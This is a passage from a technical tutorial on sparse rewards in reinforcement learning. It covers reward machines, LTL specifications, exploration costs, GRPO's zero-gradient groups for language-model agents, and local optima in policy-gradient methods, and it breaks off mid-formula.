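# Sparse Rewards and Local Optima in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Stage Tasks, and How Formal Task Specifications Help

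## Rewards, multi-stage tasks and automata

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, under rules chosen by a designer. Many useful tasks have several stages that must be completed in a fixed order, and the easiest reward to write for such a task is 1 when the whole task is complete and 0 otherwise. This reward is called sparse because it is zero on almost every step, and an agent learns nothing from most of its early experience with it. If a smaller reward is easier to reach, the agent may also settle on a local optimum, which is a behavior that no small change improves, even though a very different behavior is better.

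One remedy is to give the learner a formal description of the task, written in temporal logic or as an automaton (a finite set of states with event-triggered transitions between them). Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the real world, but most learning algorithms treat that program as a black box. An agent with access to the program's structure could use the fact that a delivery has two stages to learn faster.

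### The decision problem and how agents learn

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. A state $s \in S$ describes the environment at one step, and an action $a \in A$ is something the agent can do there. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

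A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent does better by finishing sooner. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which $\gamma = 0.99$ and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state.

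Q-learning is a method that keeps an estimate $q(s, a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a) \right]$$

Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if it stores its estimates in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Replacing the table with a neural network makes large problems manageable but removes that guarantee.

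Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. They estimate the gradient of the expected return from sampled trajectories, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, and move the parameters in that direction.

Learning methods also differ in which policy's data they can learn from. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) calls the policy that collects the data the "behaviour policy" and the one being trained the "target policy". In on-policy learning, the two are the same. Basic policy-gradient methods are on-policy because they estimate the gradient from runs of the current policy. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can learn from data that a different policy collected.

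### Why the current position is not enough

For example, an office robot must fetch coffee and then bring it to the office without stepping on a decoration. This task takes place in OfficeWorld, a small test environment that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced with reward machines and that researchers still use. The environment is a grid of 12 by 9 cells with some walls. The robot moves up, down, left or right, and the state is its position. Some cells are marked as a coffee machine, the office, a decoration that breaks if the robot steps on it, or one of a few other places.

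*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful run in which a robot starts in cell (4, 6), moves left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns right to (4, 6), and then goes down through (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4), earning a reward of 1 on the last move. A second robot that started in the same cell and went down twice would make the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but should get 0 because it has brought no coffee. A reward function $r(s, a, s')$ over positions has to give both robots the same reward for that move. If both get 1, the robot learns to skip the coffee, and if both get 0, it has no reward to learn from.

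The policy has the same problem as the reward. In cell (4, 6), the first robot should go left when it has no coffee and down when it has some. A policy that takes only the position as input cannot distinguish these cases, though choosing between the two directions at random sometimes works. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a related failure in a robot that should make coffee on request. Without a record of requests, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much each cup costs. The ban on breaking decorations also requires memory, unless the episode ends as soon as the robot breaks one, because the robot's position does not show whether it broke one earlier.

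A reward of this kind is non-Markovian. It is a function $R : (S \times A)^* \to \mathbb{R}$ from whole histories of states and actions to numbers, and an MDP with such a reward is called a non-Markovian reward decision process. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give other everyday cases, such as closing a door after opening it, or entering a restricted area only with prior permission. As they point out, such a reward cannot be written as a table because there are infinitely many possible histories, so the designer needs a language for describing histories.

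### Naming events and ordering them in time

Such a language first needs a vocabulary. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a finite set of named events, here $c$ (at the coffee machine), $o$ (at the office) and $d$ (on a decoration). A labelling function $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ takes one step of experience and returns the set of events true at that step. Some authors define it on the state alone. For the move from (4, 6) to (3, 6) it returns $\{c\}$, and for a move to an unmarked cell it returns the empty set. The successful run above becomes a trace of five labels, one for the starting cell and one for each move: $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$.

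On a grid, the labelling function is a lookup, but elsewhere it can be hard to write. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot for which one event means "within distance $r$ of the shelf, holding item H123, with a weight under 10". Somebody usually has to program such a test by hand, and a new task may need new tests. Detectors also make mistakes, and Parac and colleagues observe that these mistakes cause a system that learns the automaton from experience to learn the wrong one. Even a perfect detector is not enough if the vocabulary of events is too limited, because the labels must retain enough of the history to determine the reward. For example, without the event $d$, no formula could forbid decorations.

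The second ingredient is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first proposed for specifying the behaviour of concurrent programs. It adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\lnot$). For tasks that finish, the relevant version is LTL on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define its operators as follows, for a formula evaluated at step $i$ of a trace:

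- $\mathsf{next}\ \varphi$ is true if the trace has a step $i+1$ and $\varphi$ is true there.
- $\varphi_1\ \mathsf{until}\ \varphi_2$ is true if $\varphi_2$ is true at some step $j \geq i$ and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$.
- $\mathsf{eventually}\ \varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or some later step. It abbreviates $\mathit{true}\ \mathsf{until}\ \varphi$.
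- $\mathsf{always}\ \varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ to the end. It abbreviates $\lnot\, \mathsf{eventually}\, \lnot \varphi$.

Papers usually write these operators as X, U, F and G, or use a circle for "next", a diamond for "eventually" and a box for "always".

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines*, write coffee delivery as $\mathsf{eventually}\,(c \land \mathsf{next}\ \mathsf{eventually}\ o)$: at some point the robot is at the coffee machine, and at some later point it is at the office. Their formula leaves out the decorations. To add them, replace each "eventually" with "no decoration until", a pattern that Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, use for a robot that must collect two flags while avoiding a third. The running example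 then becomes

$$\varphi = \lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ \big(c \land (\lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ o)\big)$$

We can drop the "next" operator because no cell is both a coffee machine and an office. The formula is true on the successful trace because $c$ holds at the second label, $o$ holds at the fifth, and $d$ never holds. It is false on the second robot's trace, $\{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, because $c$ never holds.

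A designer could instead keep the formula of Zheng and colleagues and add $\land\ \mathsf{always}\ \lnot d$. With "always", the robot still fails if it breaks a decoration on its way out of the office after delivering the coffee, so success is certain only when the trace ends. With "until", the task is complete when the robot reaches the office with the coffee, whatever happens next. A formula is called co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning that already guarantees success. Kwon and colleagues use only a co-safe fragment of LTL. Tasks that never end, such as a patrol, need LTL on infinite traces and a different kind of automaton.

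### The task as an automaton

We can check whether a run satisfies $\varphi$ without storing the whole trace, by tracking which of four states the robot is in. In $u_0$ the robot has no coffee, in $u_1$ it has coffee, and the other two states are success and failure. The robot starts in $u_0$, and after every step the label determines the next state.

| Current state | Event at this step | Next state | Reward |
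|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee) | coffee machine | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | failure | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else, including the office | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has coffee) | office | success | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | failure | 0 |
| $u_1$ | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

Success is an accepting state, which marks completion. Failure is a sink state, from which the robot can no longer satisfy the task. The episode ends when the automaton reaches either state. The successful run stays in $u_0$ on its first label, moves to $u_1$ on the second, stays there for the next two, and ends in success.

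Each state corresponds to the part of the formula that is still to be satisfied. In $u_0$, that is all of $\varphi$. Once the agent has the coffee, only $\lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ o$ remains. The remaining formula is "true" in the success state and "false" in the failure state. Software can derive such an automaton from a formula, or a person can draw it directly.

With the last column of the table, the automaton is a reward machine, which is an automaton that also outputs rewards. In the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues call simple, a reward machine over the events $\mathcal{P}$ has five parts, $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

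- $U$ contains the states in which the task is still open, finitely many of them, and the machine starts in $u_0 \in U$,
- $F$ contains the terminal states, also finitely many and none of them in $U$,
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ gives the next state for each state and label,
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward for each state and label.

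In the example, $U = \{u_0, u_1\}$ and $F = \{\text{success}, \text{failure}\}$. The general definition lets $\delta_r$ return a reward function over $S \times A \times S$ instead of a number, so a machine could, for instance, penalize the robot's energy use differently at each stage.

A reward machine needs only one state to express an ordinary Markovian reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on the history through finitely many regular expressions, the patterns that finite automata can recognise. These patterns can include sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. A reward machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot base a robot's reward on the total number of times the robot has visited a cell. LTL on finite traces is somewhat less expressive than finite automata. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a trace having even length, which an automaton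 can check but no LTL formula can express.

### Combining the automaton with the environment

The automaton's state is exactly the memory that the robot lacked. The product MDP attaches it to the environment state, so that a combined state is a pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ with $s \in S$ and $u \in U \cup F$. The actions and the discount factor stay as they were. For any non-terminal $u$, the transition probabilities and rewards are

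$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r'(\langle s, u \rangle, a, \langle s', u' \rangle) = \delta_r(u, L(s, a, s'))$$

The environment moves as before, and the automaton updates its state based on the label. Learning doesn't require knowing $p$ or building the product in advance. At each step the agent acts, observes the new position, applies the labelling function, looks up the new automaton state and the reward, and learns from the result.

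In the product, the two robots on their way down from (4, 5) are in different states, $\langle (4,5), u_1 \rangle$ and $\langle (4,5), u_0 \rangle$, so the same move can earn 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The reward is Markovian again, and so is the choice at (4, 6), which is left in $u_0$ and down in $u_1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best return from that cell is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ without coffee, because the reward comes on the fourth move, and 0.9 with coffee, because it comes on the second.

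*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) explains that every policy for the product corresponds to a policy for the original history-dependent problem with the same rewards, and vice versa. Any standard algorithm therefore applies, and one that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy for an MDP will find one for the task. However, the product has a larger state space. The office has 108 cells, so a Q-learning table with four actions grows from 432 entries to 864 for the two non-terminal automaton states. This table is still small, but the number of combined states grows in proportion to the number of automaton states, which is why Brafman and colleagues look for the smallest memory that makes the reward Markovian.

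The product leaves the reward as sparse as before. The robot still receives 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, including the step from $u_0$ to $u_1$. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, make the same point about products for endless tasks, where an agent may reach several intermediate automaton states and have no way to evaluate them. Kwon and colleagues warn that learning a good policy from rewards of this kind can take hundreds of thousands of exploratory episodes. In the office, if the Q-learning table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the robot first completes a delivery, so until then fetching the coffee has the same value as any other action.

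## Why sparse rewards waste experience

### Learning from an episode without reward

The office robot's Q-learning table stays at zero until the first delivery because every step of an episode without reward produces the same update:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow 0 + \alpha \left[ 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0 \right] = 0$$

Until its first success, a Q-learning agent with a Q-table initialised to zero and a reward only at the goal follows a random walk, whatever its learning rate. The robot keeps choosing its actions at random whether it fetched coffee and came within one cell of the office or broke a decoration on its first move. Whitehead (1991) used this fact in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* to analyse how long learning takes.

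Even the first success changes little. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the robot happens to make the four-move delivery from cell (4, 6). Only the entry for the last move rises, to 0.5. If the robot repeats the delivery, the entry for the third move rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.23$, because that move now leads to a state with some value. The value spreads back one move per delivery, so going left for the coffee has a value of zero until the fourth delivery, when it reaches about 0.05. Algorithms that store old steps and learn from them repeatedly can spread the value faster, but they still need a first delivery.

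A policy-gradient method has the same problem. From one episode, it estimates the gradient as

$$\hat{g} = \sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, and $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the usual return that makes the gradient less noisy. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. In an episode without reward every $G_t$ is zero, so with a baseline of zero the whole sum is zero. A baseline of 0.1 would make every action in the episode slightly less likely. However, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over actions drawn from the policy is zero, so these changes cancel out over many episodes and don't move the robot towards the coffee.

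### Language-model agents that fail every attempt

Developers also train language-model agents with rewards of this kind. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, describe web navigation and software engineering tasks in which the model gets feedback only at the end of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common training algorithm for such tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

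$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage replaces $G_t - b$ in the policy gradient for every action in the attempt. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If all eight fail, every numerator is zero, so the gradient is zero.

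*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes one such group, in which a model with access to a code interpreter failed a problem eight times. Four attempts used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ended after a single failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, and settled on an algorithm that tracked the wrong quantities. Failing to run code and choosing the wrong algorithm need different corrections, but all eight attempts earned the same reward, so the gradient was exactly zero.

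*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the model solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For $p = 0.01$ and eight attempts, that is 92% of groups. A group has no gradient if its attempts all fail or all succeed. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, are most common at $p = 1/2$, where they make up more than 99% of groups of eight. It also proves that a group with one success has the same total squared advantage as a group with four. Harder tasks therefore produce fewer mixed groups, but the update from each mixed group is no weaker.

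These failures are common on hard problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set within 16 attempts per problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that zero gradients hold a model back, because a worse model would fail more problems anyway. *RSPO* (2026) provides a more direct test by adding rewards for intermediate steps during training. It reports a success rate 5.7% higher than GRPO's in ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks.

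Some variants of GRPO avoid uniform groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which replaces these groups with new samples, and GRESO, which skips tasks it predicts will be uninformative. Resampling gives each update something to learn from but requires extra attempts, while skipping reduces wasted computation. With either method, a model still learns nothing from a task it never solves.

### How long the first success takes

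For example, an agent may need to make $n$ correct moves in a row to get through a corridor. At each step, one of its two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, so it needs $2^n$ attempts on average. That is about a thousand attempts for 10 moves, a million for 20, and $10^{15}$ for 50.

The same multiplication applies to the stages of a task. Suppose a task has four subgoals, and an agent that explores at random finds each one with probability 0.1 per episode, provided it has reached the one before. It completes the task with probability $0.1^4 = 0.0001$, so the first completion takes 10,000 episodes on average. The chance of no completion in 10,000 episodes is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%.

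An agent that could learn each stage after completing it once would find the first subgoal after about 10 episodes, then go straight there in later episodes and explore for the second. Each further subgoal would take about another 10 episodes, for a total of about 40. In general, if exploration completes each of $n$ stages with probability $p$, the agent needs about $1/p^n$ episodes when only finishing the whole task is rewarded, and about $n/p$ when it can learn each stage as it finds it.

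The figure of 40 depends on some generous assumptions:

- The agent can tell when it has reached a subgoal.
- One success is enough to learn a stage perfectly, and the agent never forgets it.
- Repeating the earlier stages leaves enough time in the episode to keep the chance of finding the next subgoal at 0.1.
- No way of reaching one subgoal makes the next one harder to reach.

Relaxing these assumptions raises the total, but often by much less than the factor of 250 between 40 and 10,000. If the agent repeats each learned stage with probability 0.9 instead of 1, the total rises from 40 episodes to about 47. If it needs 50 successes to learn a stage, the total rises to about 2,000. The assumption that the agent recognises subgoals matters most, because an agent that sees only the final reward cannot tell when it has completed a stage.

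Long tasks for language models have the same structure. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. The original model gave the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But small differences added up over a successful run, so the original model was extremely unlikely to produce the full sequence.

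### Classical results on exploration time

Whitehead's analysis covers environments in which every action can be undone and no state is more than $k$ steps from the goal. Let $P_+$ be the probability that a random action takes the agent further from the goal, given that it changes the distance at all. If $P_+$ is above 1/2, the expected time to learn a solution grows at least exponentially with $k$, with base $P_+/(1 - P_+)$. For $P_+ = 0.55$ the base is 1.22, so increasing $k$ by 10 multiplies the time by about 7. If $P_+$ is exactly 1/2, the growth is only linear. Whitehead expects $P_+$ to be above 1/2 in many interesting tasks, such as a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. Most of the robot's actions would be useless or would undo earlier work.

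Trying actions systematically may not help. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *Easy and Hard Testbeds for Real-Time Search Algorithms*, studied a rule that always picks the action the agent has tried least often in its current state. In a chain of $n$ states where every state except the first has an action that leads back to the start, this rule can need $3 \times 2^{n-2} - 2$ actions to reach the goal, or about 786,000 for 20 states. In a grid where the agent can reverse every move, the number of actions the rule needs is only polynomial in the number of cells. The office without its decorations is such a grid. Decorations that end the episode make it more like the chain, because the robot loses all its progress after one wrong step.

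Whether exploration takes exponential time also depends on how the designer sets up the rewards. In *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993), the agent receives −1 for every action until it reaches the goal. Actions it has tried then have negative values while untried actions still have a value of 0, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action keeps trying new ones. It reaches the goal within $O(n^3)$ actions, where $n$ is the number of states. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) showed that changing the initial values also avoids exponential time.

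The $n^3$ result assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The office violates the second assumption because the episode ends when the robot steps on a decoration. With a reward of −1 per move and 1 for a delivery, a four-move delivery earns −3 in total, while stepping on a decoration two moves away earns −2, so the move penalty makes failure the better choice. The number of states can also be enormous. A robot that sees through a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so almost every action it considers is untried.

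### Deep exploration

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, studied a harder version of the corridor. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid, and each action moves it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The agent can open the chest only by going right at every step, and the small penalties for these moves add up to 0.01 over the episode. The agent doesn't know which of its two actions moves it right in any given cell.

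The most common exploration methods follow the current value estimates and add some random actions. In Osband and colleagues' example, avoiding the chest has the higher estimated value, because the chest's expected value is zero and reaching it incurs a penalty. Only a long run of random choices can take the agent to the chest, so learning takes on the order of $2^N$ episodes. An optimistic agent, which assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, goes right whenever it knows how. It learns how to go right in at least one new cell per episode, so it finishes within $N$ episodes.

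Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, in which the agent accepts less reward now to reach a place where it can learn something later. In their method, the agent randomly draws a value function from those that fit the data so far and follows it for a whole episode. About half of the drawn functions give the chest an optimistic value, so the agent can expect to learn the best policy within $2N$ episodes.

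For $N = 50$, the difference is between 100 episodes and about $10^{15}$. However, the agent in this example already knows the layout of the grid, the location of the chest and the two things the chest might contain. Optimism is efficient here because there is only one place to be optimistic about. An agent that knew nothing about the task would have to be optimistic about every cell it had not visited.

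### When random exploration is enough

If exploration always took exponentially long, reinforcement learning with random actions would hardly ever work, but it often does. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, offer an explanation based on a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each sequence with $m$ runs of random play, and chooses the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, it needs about $T^2 A^H$ steps of experience in total, where

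$$H = k + \log_A m$$

for the best choice of $k$ and $m$. They call $H$ the effective horizon.

When only one sequence of $T$ actions earns a reward, a correct first action followed by random play succeeds with probability $A^{-(T-1)}$. The algorithm needs roughly $A^{T-1}$ runs to notice that the action was good, so $H$ is about $T$ and learning takes exponentially long. When every correct action earns a reward of 1, a few runs are enough and $H$ is small. $H$ stays small even if the agent receives all those rewards at the end of the episode, so delay alone does not make exploration hard. Sparse rewards are hard because almost all random runs have the same return, so the agent cannot tell a good first action from a bad one.

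To test the idea, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built complete tables of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games and other benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing whichever action had the highest average return when followed by random play. PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO solved that environment in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$.

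*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to versions of these environments in which the agent's previous action repeats 25% of the time. The same kind of greedy choice was still close to optimal in more than half of them. Computing the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment, so the measure is more useful for explaining why an algorithm worked than for deciding beforehand whether to rely on random exploration.

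### Novelty bonuses and Go-Explore

If the task provides no reward for a long time, the designer can give the agent a different reason to explore. A count-based bonus adds a reward for visiting states the agent has rarely seen, often of the form

$$r^{+}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. Q-learning now has something to learn from an episode without task reward, and its updates pass the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent returns to the edge of the area it knows. In environments with too many states to count, a model of how familiar an observation looks can replace $N(s)$.

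The bonus depends on what the agent has seen, regardless of what the task requires. Suppose the office also has 20 drawers that the robot can open and close. The robot can earn a bonus for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of open and closed drawers without fetching any coffee. Ignoring part of the state can cause the opposite problem. If the count covers only the robot's position, the robot gets little bonus for carrying coffee through cells it has already visited empty-handed, even though it still has to learn this part of the task.

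Osband and colleagues make a related criticism of familiarity models. The designer's choice of model determines which states count as similar, and the agent doesn't learn this from the task, so the bonus works well only if those similarities happen to suit the task. For language-model agents, Wang and colleagues argue that bonuses for novelty or curiosity either require too much computation or are badly suited to the huge number of possible states and actions, although they did not test this claim.

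*Go-Explore* (2019) tests a different approach on Atari games with sparse rewards. The algorithm groups similar situations into "cells" and saves a sequence of actions that leads to each cell. It repeatedly picks a saved cell, returns to it, and explores from there with up to 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the previous one. This phase uses no neural network and relies on the game being deterministic, so that the same actions always lead to the same place. A second phase trains a policy that can cope with randomness.

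An agent that returns to a saved cell doesn't have to repeat the earlier stages by luck. In the four-subgoal example, an agent that has saved the third subgoal can start there and find the fourth with probability 0.1 per attempt. But Go-Explore has no description of the task, so it cannot identify this cell as more important than the others. If it has saved 1,000 cells and chooses among them equally often, only one attempt in 1,000 starts from the third subgoal, so finding the fourth this way takes about 10,000 attempts on average.

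Go-Explore also depends on how cells are defined. If the cells record only the robot's position, Go-Explore doesn't distinguish the robot with coffee from the robot without it, and may save only the route without coffee. The original algorithm groups situations by a hand-designed rule, which *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) replaces with a learned one. A learned rule still has no information about the order of the stages. Bagatella and colleagues get that order from the task's automaton and use it to compute their exploration bonuses.

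## How agents settle on poor behaviour

An agent may stop improving long before it can complete its task. Its learning curve, a plot of return against training time, then goes flat. A flat curve can have three causes:

- On a plateau, nearby policies have nearly equal returns, so learning has almost no direction to follow, even if a long series of small steps would lead to a much better policy.
- At a local optimum, no small change improves the return.
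- In premature commitment, the agent could still improve, but it has stopped trying the actions that would show it how.

Longer training can be enough on a plateau, but it doesn't help at a local optimum. More varied data helps an agent that has committed to one behaviour too early.

### Four forks

Suppose an agent has to pass four forks in a row. At each fork it takes the mission branch with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves, which ends the episode. Completing the mission pays 10, leaving at the first fork pays 1, and leaving later pays 0. Without discounting, the expected return and its slope are

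$$J(p) = 10p^4 + (1 - p), \qquad J'(p) = 40p^3 - 1$$

The best policy is $p = 1$, with a return of 10. At $p = 0.1$ the agent completes the mission only once in 10,000 episodes, so the slope of the return with respect to $p$ is −0.96 and learning lowers $p$ until it reaches 0. That policy has a return of 1 and is a local optimum, because raising $p$ to 0.01 lowers the return to 0.99. Learning moves $p$ towards 1 only if it starts above $(1/40)^{1/3} \approx 0.29$.

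An agent that chooses at random between two branches starts at $p = 0.5$ and learns to complete the mission. If each fork has ten branches and nine of them are exits, the agent starts at $p = 0.1$ and learns to leave. Longer tasks raise the threshold. With ten forks it is about 0.60, so even the agent with two branches learns to leave.

Without the reward for leaving, the return is $10p^4$. Its slope at $p = 0.1$ is 0.04, small but positive, so this is a plateau. With 20 forks, the slope at the same point is $2 \times 10^{-17}$, and no realistic amount of training would noticeably change the agent's behaviour.

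The designer can remove the local optimum by splitting the final 10 into payments of 2.5 for each fork passed. The slope becomes

$$-1 + 2.5\,(1 + 2p + 3p^2 + 4p^3)$$

which is at least 1.5 everywhere. This works because passing the first fork now pays more than leaving there. If leaving paid 3, the slope at $p = 0$ would be negative again.

Other tasks contain similar traps. An agent may ignore a constraint in its LTL formula to collect an easier reward, or reach one subgoal in a way that makes the next one harder to reach.

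### When local optima exist

The agent above uses the same $p$ at every fork, as it would if it could not tell the forks apart. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an even smaller example of this kind. An agent moves between a left state, where staying carries a penalty of 1 per step, and a right state, where staying carries none. Switching carries a penalty of 2. If the discount factor is above 1/2, the best policy always chooses right. But an agent that chooses right with the same small probability in both states is penalized for switching to the right state and soon penalized again for switching back, so learning reduces that probability to zero.

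Giving the agent a separate probability at each fork is not enough to remove the trap. The return is then

$$J = 1 - p_1 + 10\,p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$$

If all four probabilities start at 0.1, the slope is −0.99 for $p_1$ and only 0.01 for each of the others. The agent learns to leave at the first fork, and after that it never reaches the later forks or learns about them.

Starting some episodes at the later forks does remove it. An agent that starts at the fourth fork learns to continue, because leaving there gives no reward. It then learns to continue at the third fork, and then at the second. Once $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are close to 1, the slope for $p_1$ is close to 9, and the agent learns to take the mission branch at the first fork too.

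Bhandari and Russo prove a general version of this result. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, every policy with no direction of improvement is globally optimal if the agent can represent every stochastic policy and episodes can start in any state that an optimal policy visits. Multi-stage tasks usually violate the condition on starting states, because every episode begins at the first stage. A neural network may also be unable to represent every stochastic policy, because changing its behaviour in one state changes its behaviour in others.

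### Vanishing gradients

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied what a small gradient reveals about a policy. In a softmax policy, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$. The gradient of the expected return $V$ is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$$

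where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in $s$, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice there. The gradient can be small because no action has a large advantage, which means that the policy is good. It can also be small because the agent rarely visits the states where it could improve, or rarely chooses the better action when it gets there.

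For policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

$$V^* - V^\pi \leq \left( \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)} \right) G$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, $V^*$ is its return and $G$ measures how steeply the return rises in the best available direction. If $\pi^*$ spends 10% of its time in a state where the current policy spends 0.001%, the ratio is 10,000, so a small gradient guarantees very little.

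They also give an example in which the gradient almost disappears. An agent with four actions must move along a chain of $H + 2$ states to reach the only reward, and in every state it chooses the correct action with probability below 1/4. For long enough chains, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. With $H = 600$, this bound is below $10^{-71}$, while the policy's return is at least about 75 below the best possible. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help.

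These gradients are exact, so the problem is not a lack of samples. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods designed for systematic exploration solve the chain in polynomial time.

If episodes can start in every state, gradient ascent on a softmax policy with exact gradients and a small enough step size eventually converges to an optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues could not prove how long this takes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that with step size $\eta$ it can take

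$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|S|^{2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

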